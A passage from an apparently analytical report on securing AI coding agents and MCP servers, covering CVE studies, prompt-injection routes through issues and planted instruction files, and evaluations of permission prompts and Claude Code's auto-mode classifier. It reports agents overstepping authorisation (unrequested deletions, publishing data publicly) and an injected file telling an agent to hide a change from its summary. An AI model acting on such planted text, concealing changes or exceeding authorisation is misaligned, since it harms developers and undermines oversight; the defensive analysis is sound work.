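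The weak point is the list of protected files. Microsoft had to repair Copilot twice, and Kiro's problem came back in another location. Embrace The Red adds that developers often keep several agents' settings in one project, so one agent can loosen the rules for another. A harness that protects only its own settings files would allow this. A shell command can also write to a file that the editing tool is blocked from changing, so the protection has to cover every process the agent starts. Even then, a risk remains because the agent must be able to write the project's code, and other programs will later run some of that code outside any sandbox.

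Instruction files are harder to lock because developers often want the agent to update them. Showing each change to a person is a reasonable compromise, but it only covers changes the agent makes. NVIDIA demonstrated a malicious code library that detected Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file itself. The file told the agent to add a long delay to the developer's program and to leave the delay out of its summary of the changes. OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library. OpenAI is mostly right, since the library was already running its own code on the machine. But the file also lets an attacker put harmful code into the developer's own program, under the name of an agent whose work the developer may not check closely.

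Requiring the user to approve each new MCP server covers cases that protecting files does not, because it applies however the entry got into the configuration. The prompt must keep the server's program from running until the user answers, which Kiro's pop-up failed to do. It should also show the whole command, and any change to the command should cancel the approval. These steps would stop a server the user never asked for, if the user notices that it is unfamiliar. The people who installed the fake cryptocurrency tools would still have approved them, because they wanted the tools and the command would have looked like any other.

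## Ordinary software bugs in MCP servers and agent software

A server that the user chose and approved can still contain programming mistakes. Many of the flaws reported in MCP servers are types that existed decades before language models, and programmers have known how to prevent them for nearly as long. This counts against the idea that the flaws share one cause. If most of the trouble came from careless programming, careful programming would fix it, and an outsider's ability to deceive the model would matter much less.

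### What the CVE catalogue contains

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, November 2026) searched the CVE catalogue for MCP flaws disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. The search returned 119 records, or 108 after duplicates and invalid entries were removed. Most of these had nothing to do with the Model Context Protocol, because chip makers and Linux driver developers use the same initials for other things. After reading the descriptions, the researchers kept 36. They then dropped 8 that mentioned the protocol only in passing and 4 that were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

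They rate 14 of the 24 flaws as critical and 7 as high. Seven of the 24 are command injection, in which a program builds a command from text it receives and part of that text runs as a separate command. Five are path traversal, in which a file path leads outside the folder the program should stay in. They class four more as remote code execution, which lets an attacker run code on someone else's machine. They trace 18 of the 24 to poor input validation, where software passed on a value without checking it properly. Weak access control contributed to four and gaps in the protocol to three, with some overlap.

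One of the 24 was included by mistake. *CVE-2025-68205 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a bug in a Linux audio driver called nvhdmi-mcp, which is unrelated to the Model Context Protocol. Two researchers had checked the filtering, but they reviewed only 30 excluded records, so they could not have caught one that was wrongly kept. Removing it leaves 23 and hardly changes the proportions.

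The choice of records matters more. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar search, run in February 2026, that found 35 flaws in open-source MCP servers alone, whereas He and colleagues list only 11 in servers, including the audio driver. Adding 18 reports from GitHub brought Shi and colleagues' total to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. In 81% of these vulnerabilities, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation without an adequate check. The two samples differ widely in size but show the same main kind of mistake. They probably overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

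Neither sample shows how common these bugs are, because both contain only reported flaws. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers for known patterns. It flagged command injection in 1.06% of them, or an estimated 0.18% after correcting for false alarms. So command injection dominates the reports even though very few servers seem to have it.

### The mistakes in Anthropic's Git server

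Anthropic maintains an official MCP server for Git, which lets a model read, search and change repositories. The security company Cyata found three flaws in it and reported them in June 2025, according to The Hacker News' *three flaws in anthropic mcp git server* (2026). Anthropic accepted the reports that September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*, and had fixed all three flaws by December.

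CVE-2025-68144 affected the tools for comparing versions of a project and switching between them. These tools pass a version name to Git, which also accepts options that change what it does and recognises them by how they are written. The server didn't check whether it had received a name or an option, so a value written like an option could make Git overwrite a file elsewhere on the machine, as NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025) explains. He et al. describe the result as running shell commands, which goes further than the official record. The repaired server rejects values that look like options and confirms that the name belongs to a real version.

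CVE-2025-68145 was a missing path check. A user could start the server with a setting meant to restrict it to one repository, but the server never checked later requests against that setting. A tool call could therefore operate on any other repository that the server's process could access. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68145 Detail*, the fix resolves both the permitted path and the requested path before comparing them.

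The third flaw let the server create a repository in any folder, and Anthropic removed that tool. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists a fourth, from January 2026, which was another missing path check, in the tool that selects files for the next commit. Each tool needed its own correct check, so fixing one did not protect the others. VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* describes a September 2026 flaw in a different Git server, whose programmers independently made the same mistake of not distinguishing options from version names.

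He and colleagues list the first three flaws as critical. GitHub, which assigned the identifiers, scored the argument flaw at 6.3 and the missing path check at 6.4, both medium. The Hacker News also lists a score of 8.1 (high) for the argument flaw under an older version of the scoring system. The large share of flaws that the dataset rates as critical is therefore less reliable than its findings about types and causes.

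### How the model opens a route to the bug

The argument flaw is a vulnerability because the model supplies the values that the MCP server passes to Git, and it does so after reading text from strangers. If only the developer supplied them, the flaw would be little more than a nuisance, since the developer could already damage the same files. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* says that a readme file, an issue or a web page is enough for an attack. That text leads the model to call the comparison tool with an unusual value, the server passes the value to Git, and Git overwrites a file. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure* quotes Cyata as saying that whoever influences the model's context can trigger calls "with attacker-controlled arguments".

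This bug matters mainly when the user has limited what the agent can do, because a deceived model with an unrestricted shell could overwrite the file directly. A cautious developer might approve the comparison tool in advance, since comparing two versions shouldn't change anything. Because of the bug, that approval also covered writing to files. Cyata found that an attacker could also run code if the agent had a filesystem server connected.

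Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, tested this route on a large scale. Their system first analyses a server's source code without running it, looking for paths that carry a tool's input, without an adequate check, to a function that runs commands, opens files or fetches web addresses. It also records which tool each path starts from. A language model then writes plain-language requests and sends them to an agent connected to a running copy of the server. Monitoring code records whether the input reaches the dangerous function, and the system uses the result to revise the request. Sun and colleagues counted a vulnerability only if the agent called the intended tool, the input reached the function, and something observable happened. They excluded tools whose whole purpose is to run commands.

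VIPER-MCP confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities across 39,884 repositories, and 67 of the vulnerabilities had CVE identifiers when the paper appeared. The agents often inadvertently interfered with the attacks by correcting odd-looking web addresses and neutralising stray punctuation, so the server received a harmless value. In one case the attack took eight rounds of revision.

This tidying provides little defence. In a separate test on 130 servers with known flaws, Sun and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to write the requests and tried five models as the agent. With each model, the attack triggered a flaw in 83 to 88 of the servers. All five models were fairly small or old, and the best current models would probably refuse more.

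VIPER-MCP's own error rate is misleadingly low. It missed only 10 of the 130 flawed servers, but 67 of the 130 were in the test because VIPER-MCP had already found them. The misses involved kinds of bug that it does not look for, so they must all be among the other 63 servers, where the miss rate is about 16%.

The requests also went straight to the agent as if a user had typed them. An attack through text in an issue is harder, because the model must first treat the text as something to act on. The results show that a model can pass a harmful value to code with a long-known kind of bug, but they don't show how often planted text would make it do so.

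### Bugs in the checks around the agent

The software meant to contain agents has ordinary bugs too. In *Bad Vibes*, a talk for Palo Alto Networks at Black Hat Asia 2026, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman counted more than 80 bug reports to the makers of many coding agents. Their tables list 26 command injections, 43 file-access problems, and 13 sandbox escapes. The reports had led to 18 CVEs, some not yet public, so anyone relying on the CVE catalogue would have seen fewer than a quarter of the reported bugs.

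These bugs were in the code that decides which commands may run without an approval prompt, which files the agent may change, and what a confined process can reach. These checks are meant to block actions the agent shouldn't take, so an outsider normally has to deceive the model into proposing such an action and then use the bug to get it past the check.

### Servers that do not check who is calling

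Many MCP servers hold a login to another service and use it for every tool call they receive. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (March 2026), Huang, Dai and colleagues examined whether servers check who sent the call. They traced the code from each tool to the sensitive operation it performs and looked for a check that applied to the current caller. If the code left this unclear, they ran the server to see whether the call succeeded.

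The study classed 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%) as insecure. Some had no authorisation check. Others logged in once and reused the result for everyone, or relied on a shared record that did not identify the caller. One group, for example, starts with a powerful token for Slack or a cloud account and uses it for any program that can send a request. The study classed 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 with no result, so nearly 53% of the classified servers were insecure. In a validation sample, however, the analysis missed 8 to 10% of authorisation checks, which would cause some secure servers to be classed as insecure.

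A much larger caveat is that the study assumes an attacker can already send calls to the server. A local server that uses the stdio transport takes calls only from the application that started it, so it has little need to authenticate callers. Huang, Dai and colleagues ran such servers through a proxy that gave them all the same interface. Their percentage therefore describes servers that don't check who is calling, and strangers can reach only some of these. In a separate look at 87 widely used projects, they found 8 (about 9%) whose authentication problems could let an attacker run commands remotely. This figure is probably a better guide to the danger.

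Strangers can reach some MCP servers directly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a scan of 7,973 servers on the public internet, most of which lacked OAuth, the standard kind of login for remote servers. Its own live tests of such servers led to security advisories registered on GitHub. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

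A server that carries out requests from any caller is a confused deputy even with no model involved, as Hardy's compiler was. It has standing authority and doesn't check who asked for an action, which are the last two premises of the common cause.

### Bugs that need no model

DNS rebinding lets a web page send requests to a program on the visitor's own machine. Browsers normally keep a page from reading other sites' data, and they tell sites apart by name. After the page loads, the attacker points the site's name at the visitor's machine, so later requests go there while the browser still treats them as requests to the same site. A local MCP server that listens for HTTP requests will answer them unless it checks which site they were meant for. The official TypeScript library for MCP left this check off by default until version 1.24.0 (CVE-2025-66414). The attack only requires the developer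 to visit the page, and it works even if the agent is idle.

Two other cases in He and colleagues' dataset begin with a file or a link. Orval, which generates code from a description of a web service, copied one field of the description into the code without sanitizing it, so a malicious description could run commands on the developer's machine. In Dive, a desktop application for MCP, clicking a crafted link could add an attacker's server with too little confirmation.

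*Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports a flaw that Pillar Security found in the coding agent OpenCode. When a developer on Windows connected to a remote MCP server, the server supplied a web address for the login page. OpenCode passed the address through a command shell, which could run part of it as a command, so a malicious server could run programs on the developer's computer. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, replied that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", but fixed the flaw in September 2026 without a CVE or an advisory. The reply is weak, because a developer who agrees to use a remote server's tools has not agreed to let it run programs on their computer.

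### How far the common cause extends

| How an outsider reaches the bug | Examples | Would a model that never obeyed outsiders' text prevent the attack? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only through a deceived model | Anthropic's Git server, run locally; most bugs in agents' own checks | Yes |
| Through a deceived model or directly | Servers open to the network that pass on unchecked values or obey any caller | No, because the direct route remains |
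| Without a model | DNS rebinding, Orval, Dive, OpenCode's login | No |

The same bug can belong in either of the first two rows, depending on how the server is run. He and colleagues say that bugs in servers are exploitable "without any LLM involvement", which is true once an attacker can send the server a request. When the server runs locally over stdio, an outsider can usually do that only through the model. If the same server is on a network, the outsider no longer needs the model. CVE entries often omit how people run the product, so the records alone aren't enough to sort the whole dataset. But at least 6 of its 23 genuine entries need no model: two cases of DNS rebinding, two bugs in Orval, the one in Dive, and a secret key hard-coded in another product.

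The common architectural cause therefore does not account for all these flaws. It explains nothing in the last row and only one of the routes in the middle row. In the first row, it explains how outsiders reach the bug, but the bug itself is a programmer's mistake. It also explains why some of these mistakes became vulnerabilities, since a model that reads strangers' text now fills in values that only the user used to supply.

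### What input validation fixes

Input validation helps in all three rows because it works no matter who sends the harmful value. Sun and colleagues describe three methods. A program can pass values to another program as separate arguments instead of pasting them into a command for the shell to interpret. It can accept only values on a permitted list. Or it can check that a file path really leads to somewhere inside the permitted folder. They consider the first method the strongest because it removes the opportunity for injection and does not depend on recognising bad input.

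Passing arguments separately would not have been enough to protect Anthropic's Git server, because Git itself treated the value as an option. The server also had to check what the value meant. OpenCode added a check on the type of web address, but this was not enough because a harmful address can be of an ordinary type. Pillar Security says the effective fix was an update to another package, which now quotes the address so that the shell cannot run part of it.

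Checks that look for bad values are easy to get wrong. Shi and colleagues describe a server that converts web pages to text and could be made to fetch pages from private networks. A contributor added a filter for private addresses, but a user later pointed out that attackers could bypass it.

Shi and colleagues propose leaving the code unchanged, adding security guidance to the tool's description, and having the model review its own call. On 792 malicious prompts, this cut the attack success rate to 0.13%. The approach could be useful until the server is fixed, but it again relies on the model's judgement, and it doesn't protect against a caller who sends requests directly to the server.

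Validation also can't catch a well-formed call that nobody authorised. When Invariant Labs' planted issue led Claude to open private repositories, the repository names were real and the owner's token covered them, so GitHub's server had no invalid value to reject.

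## Permission prompts, answered by a person or by a classifier

When a planted issue leads an agent to make a valid request that its user never wanted, the harness can still hold the request at an action gate, which approves or blocks one proposed action at a time. Either a person answers a permission prompt or an action classifier decides.

### What a gate can decide

The person or classifier answering a permission prompt sees the proposed action, but seldom the text that caused it. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the account's owner would have seen a request to read a private repository, but not the stranger's issue that led to it. In Tenet's attack, the developer would have seen a request to run a package installation command. Developers approve both kinds of request in their ordinary work.

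The person or classifier therefore judges whether the action fits the task, without establishing who asked for it. This leaves premise 4 of the common cause in place (no deterministic check ties an action to the party who asked). Judging the action works well if it would be wrong whoever had asked, such as sending a password file to an unknown server. It works badly if the answer depends on something outside the request, such as what a script contains or whose branch the agent is about to delete.

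Some attacks never reach a permission check. Kiro started the attackers' MCP server when it reloaded a settings file, and the agents affected by Plugin4Shell installed the wrong code under an approval the user had already given. The model did not propose running the program in either case, so there was no tool call to block. A permission prompt also has to show the whole action, but hidden characters in a tool's description can prevent this.

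### Prompts, allow-rules and modes

Claude Code has six permission modes, which differ in what the agent may do without asking and in what happens when it tries to do anything else. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes them in detail.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Reading project files, read-only commands | The user answers a prompt |
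| Accept edits | Also edits and common file commands in the working folder | The user answers a prompt |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | The classifier or the user reviews commands; edits normally wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, and most edits in the working folder | The classifier decides |
| Don't ask | Whatever Manual mode allows, plus actions the user approved in advance | The harness refuses them |
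| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few especially destructive actions still need approval |

The "don't ask" mode suits build jobs, where nobody is present to answer prompts. Anthropic also prevents a project's own settings file from starting a session in auto or bypass mode, which closes one route of attack through hostile project files.

Users can add rules on top of any mode. An allow-rule lets matching actions run without a prompt, an ask-rule forces a prompt, and a deny-rule blocks the action even in bypass mode. Anthropic stresses that the harness enforces these rules, not the model. An instruction file can tell the model never to publish code, but planted text may override that instruction. A deny-rule still applies when the model has been fooled, but it matches the command as written, so it may miss another command with the same effect.

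The breadth of an allow-rule matters more than the number of rules. A rule that permits any Python program lets the agent do almost anything the user's account can do. Even a rule that only permits running a project's tests lets the agent run code it wrote itself if it can edit those tests without asking.

### How often people refuse

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company had reported 93% in March. Anthropic sees the high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of individual actions.

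The approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. Most proposed commands are harmless, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI says its automatic reviewer for Codex, a separate agent that grades requests to leave the sandbox, approves around 99% of them, and fatigue doesn't explain that rate. Plans may also be rejected more often because they contain more to disagree with.

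Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a shell allow-rule by hand, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users, which would mean nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets almost anything through, or shares of the rule-writers, which would mean about half did. At some point, 62% of users had used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

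For many developers, then, the realistic alternative to a classifier is no check at all. Anthropic separately tested how well people do when a prompt appears.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

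The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

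The results of using both checks depend heavily on whether a person can overrule the classifier. If either check can stop a command, together they stop 943 (89.6%), six more than the classifier stops alone. If a person can overrule the classifier, and approves as readily as these testers did, the two checks stop only the 137 commands that both objected to, slightly fewer than people stop alone.

The second arrangement may not be quite that bad in practice. The testers had no warning that a classifier had objected, and a rare prompt with a stated reason might get more attention than the fiftieth routine one. Testers did become less attentive during the sessions, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even 17% is low, so fewer prompts alone would not make people reliable.

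People also stopped only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The classifier missed six commands, which is too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern suggests that some dangerous commands are hard for both to recognise, so a person clicking through prompts is not an independent second check.

Anthropic conducted this study of its own product and published it to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. A developer with access to a live customer database would probably read more carefully, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate for experienced developers guarding something they care about. The study also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier would have stopped harmless commands, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have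 scored 100%.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions avoids the artificial setting. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, limited to users who allow the company to use their data, and had a model grade the harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and both rates apply only to flagged sessions.

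Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant prompts. He also notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He is probably right that the classifier is better than prompts, since it would still stop considerably more dangerous commands even if careful developers stopped four times as many as the testers did.

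### How auto mode handles an action

Auto mode is now what most Claude Code users get unless they choose otherwise. It became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in mid-August 2026, and Anthropic's current documentation makes it the default for interactive terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on every plan. (Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law still start in Manual mode.)

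Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes one check on what the model reads, such as a fetched web page, and another on what it does, such as uploading a file. Before a fetched page enters the context, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans it for attempts to redirect the agent. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning that the content may be hostile and that the model should keep to the user's request. The suspicious text stays in the context, so the warning makes the model less likely to follow it but does not rule that out.

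When the model proposes the upload, the harness first applies fixed rules. The user's own allow-, ask- and deny-rules settle many actions immediately. In auto mode, however, the harness suspends allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code until the user leaves the mode, because these rules would bypass the classifier for the users who most need it. The agent can also read files and edit the project's files without the classifier, except in protected locations such as its own settings.

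The upload matches none of these exceptions, so it goes to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it allows the action, the harness runs it. Otherwise, the second stage reasons step by step about the same material and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is needed only occasionally.

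Anthropic designed the classifier to receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Omitting the results of those calls keeps hostile text in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. Omitting the agent's explanations keeps the classifier from being misled by a mistaken claim that the user had already agreed. If a page has caused the agent to try to upload private data, the classifier can compare the proposed upload only with the user's messages, and the user did not request it.

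Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The design protects the classifier from outsiders' text by discarding the evidence of where a request came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier's input doesn't show whether that number came from a reliable list or from the agent's guess.

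According to the current documentation, the protection has an exception for the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, which the classifier does receive. This is useful where the file records what a team permits, but someone who can change the file may be able to influence both the agent and the classifier meant to check it.

If the classifier blocks the upload, the model receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the harness goes back to asking the user. In March 2026, a session with no user to ask ended at that point. Now the agent continues working without running the blocked action.

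The user can also clear many blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. But since August, Anthropic has had a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets to outside parties. To carry out such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or do it by hand.

OpenAI's Codex runs most actions inside its sandbox without any approval and sends only requests to go beyond the sandbox to a reviewing agent. Sessions then stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. However, the reviewing agent doesn't examine harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox, such as deleting the project's source code.

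### The error rates from March

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the release.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
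| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With its first stage alone, auto mode's classifier would stop about one harmless action in twelve. The second stage reduces that to one in 250, which makes auto mode tolerable to use, but it also roughly triples the share of dangerous actions that get through.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 17% figure, which it calls "the honest number". It corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, so statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it misses overreach that nobody noticed.

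In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but too readily concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user had never mentioned. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording that did more good than harm.

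These tests mostly concern accidents. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager or mistaken agents because it had real examples of both. Auto mode later stopped one such action, when Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The same check can catch an agent acting on planted instructions, since the resulting action may look equally out of place, but the 17% figure doesn't measure how often it does.

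### Ambiguous requests and edits that skip the classifier

An independent test in April 2026, which involved no attacker, found a much higher miss rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. In each case the user's general aim was clear, but the request left some doubt about which items the agent should touch. A fixed policy determined which ones the user had authorised.

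The agent attempted 253 changes, 142 of which went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81%.

| Route | Unauthorised changes | Allowed | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions that the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81% |

The agent often could not find the usual command for a job, so it edited the project file that listed the jobs or stored objects instead. Anthropic exempts such edits because a developer can review and undo them through version control. This is sensible for source code, but not for a file that controls a live system, where an edit may do damage before anyone reviews it. In the benchmark, the project files stood in for live systems. Many real projects contain no such files, so the 100% figure for this route matters mainly to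 teams that manage servers or data through files in a repository.

Excluding file edits lowers the miss rate only to 70%, so most of the gap from Anthropic's 17% has another cause. Ji and colleagues put authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, such as two old jobs with similar names and different owners. To distinguish between them, the classifier would need ownership information. The agent can look this up, but the classifier doesn't receive the tool results that contain it. Anthropic's 52 cases were probably easier, because each had been conspicuous enough for someone to object.

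The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it reviewed (32%), so stricter settings would not have solved the problem. The share of tasks completed safely rose only from 29.7% without a gate to 32.8% with auto mode.

Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts more to how many things an action affects than to whether the user authorised it. It missed 94% of the unauthorised actions when the request named a single item, and 78% when the request covered a wide range. The confidence intervals they give, 83% to 100% and 66% to 89%, overlap, although Ji and colleagues say they do not. Their explanation is plausible and fits the design, but the evidence for it is weak.

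The 17% miss rate comes from a small set of accidents that people noticed, and the 81% rate comes from requests written to be difficult, so neither is the miss rate for ordinary use. Ji and colleagues ran each request once, with simulated commands and a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model and expanded its list of blocked actions, which now includes changes on a shared cluster that go beyond what the user named. Most edits in the working folder still skip the classifier.

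### Tests with planted instructions

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026 handled prompt injection. The evaluation had 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, in which hostile content was designed to make the agent leak data, commit fraud or steal a login. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model and setting.

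| Model | Without the gate | With the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's gate reduced successful attacks from 137 to 42. For the Claude models, 0.09% would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if the average covers the same three models. The gate could therefore prevent only about two attacks, so the result is almost no evidence of how good Anthropic's classifier is, though it does show that the models resisted these particular attacks very well. Anthropic presents the comparison as an illustration of layered defence, but only the OpenAI figures show a second layer stopping many attacks.

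The evaluation does not fully settle which company's product is safer. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser tools, so the evaluation did not test the protections built into each company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. However, the attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made them more effective against Claude than against GPT-5.6 Sol.

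Zero successes in 720 independent attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*.

But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, since a model that detects a trick once will probably detect it again. If all ten runs of each scenario always had the same result, the evaluation would amount to 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4%. The right figure is somewhere between the two. Running three models on the same 72 scenarios doesn't help, because it adds no new attacks.

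The 4% applies only to attacks like those in the test. The attackers had not adapted their texts to the models or the classifier under test, and adaptive attacks have defeated many filters that scored almost perfectly on fixed tests. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (August 2026), Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi, reported that an attack outside the test set succeeded in most of a small number of attempts. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" because it regards auto mode as a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee.

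Other results for the same generation of models also show a small remaining risk. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, reports that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, though only with auto mode on. It also cites a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Attackers can make repeated attempts by opening many issues or by targeting many developers with one web page.

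A test by Apollo Research measured the classifier more directly. Apollo inserted synthetic harmful actions into records of real coding sessions, so the result didn't depend on whether the agent would have been fooled. The classifier missed 12% of them at first. Anthropic then gave it more information, such as whether a repository is public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. Part of the second test used attacks that Anthropic had never received, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

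### Approving a command by its effects

Many of these errors, like people's errors, occur because the text of a command may not reveal what it does. For example, a user might ask an agent to rebuild a project, and the agent might propose the standard build command. Depending on the project's build file, that command might clear out only temporary files or delete the source code as well. A person or classifier that reads only the command cannot tell which it will do.

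*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) proposes running a command before deciding whether to approve it. Its system, CAPER, takes a snapshot of the agent's container, then runs the command there with outside network access cut off. It records which files changed, which credentials the command read and which servers it tried to contact. It then sends a short report, typically under one kilobyte, to a separate approver model. If the approver allows the command, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

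The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also used SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks that covers planted instructions, agents' own mistakes and dangerous user requests.

| Approval method | Harm on SABER | Harm with hidden tools | Safe twins blocked |
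| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and a small OpenAI model as the classifier to keep the comparison even, so their figures do not describe the product as Anthropic ships it. Auto mode might do better with Anthropic's own models, but a better classifier would still have to decide without seeing a tool's contents if it could read only the command.

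Without CAPER's report of what a command did when run, its approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, because it could not tell them from the dangerous tasks and blocked when uncertain. When a model instead predicted the command's effects from the files, harm fell to 3.9%, slightly lower than with CAPER, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. When the approver had the observed effects, it blocked 1.0% of them. Running the command therefore helps mainly by reducing the false alarms that lead people to turn a gate off.

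The same kind of report could improve prompts for people. Hall and Engelbrecht asked that agents show what a set-up command will run. A short list of changed files and attempted connections would be easier to judge than the command itself. Wu and colleagues tested only models as approvers, so it is unknown how many of the 1,053 testers would have refused after seeing such a report.

CAPER also gives up some of auto mode's protection against planted text, because its approver receives earlier tool outputs and file changes, some of which an outsider may have written. The researchers tell the approver to treat this material as evidence, not instructions, but models do not always follow such requests. Neither benchmark included an attacker who knew about CAPER. Such an attacker could try to mislead the approver through the report, spread the harm over several innocent-looking commands, or write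 a tool that behaves well until the trial run ends.

The trial run itself also has to be safe. CAPER can restore a deleted file, but it can't take back a password that a command has sent to someone else. YoloFS, an earlier system that lets commands run and leaves the agent to undo any damage, had this problem on SABER, where 21.2% of its tasks ended in harm, slightly more than with no approval. CAPER avoids this problem only because the container blocks outside connections while the command runs.

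## Sandboxes and what still crosses their boundary

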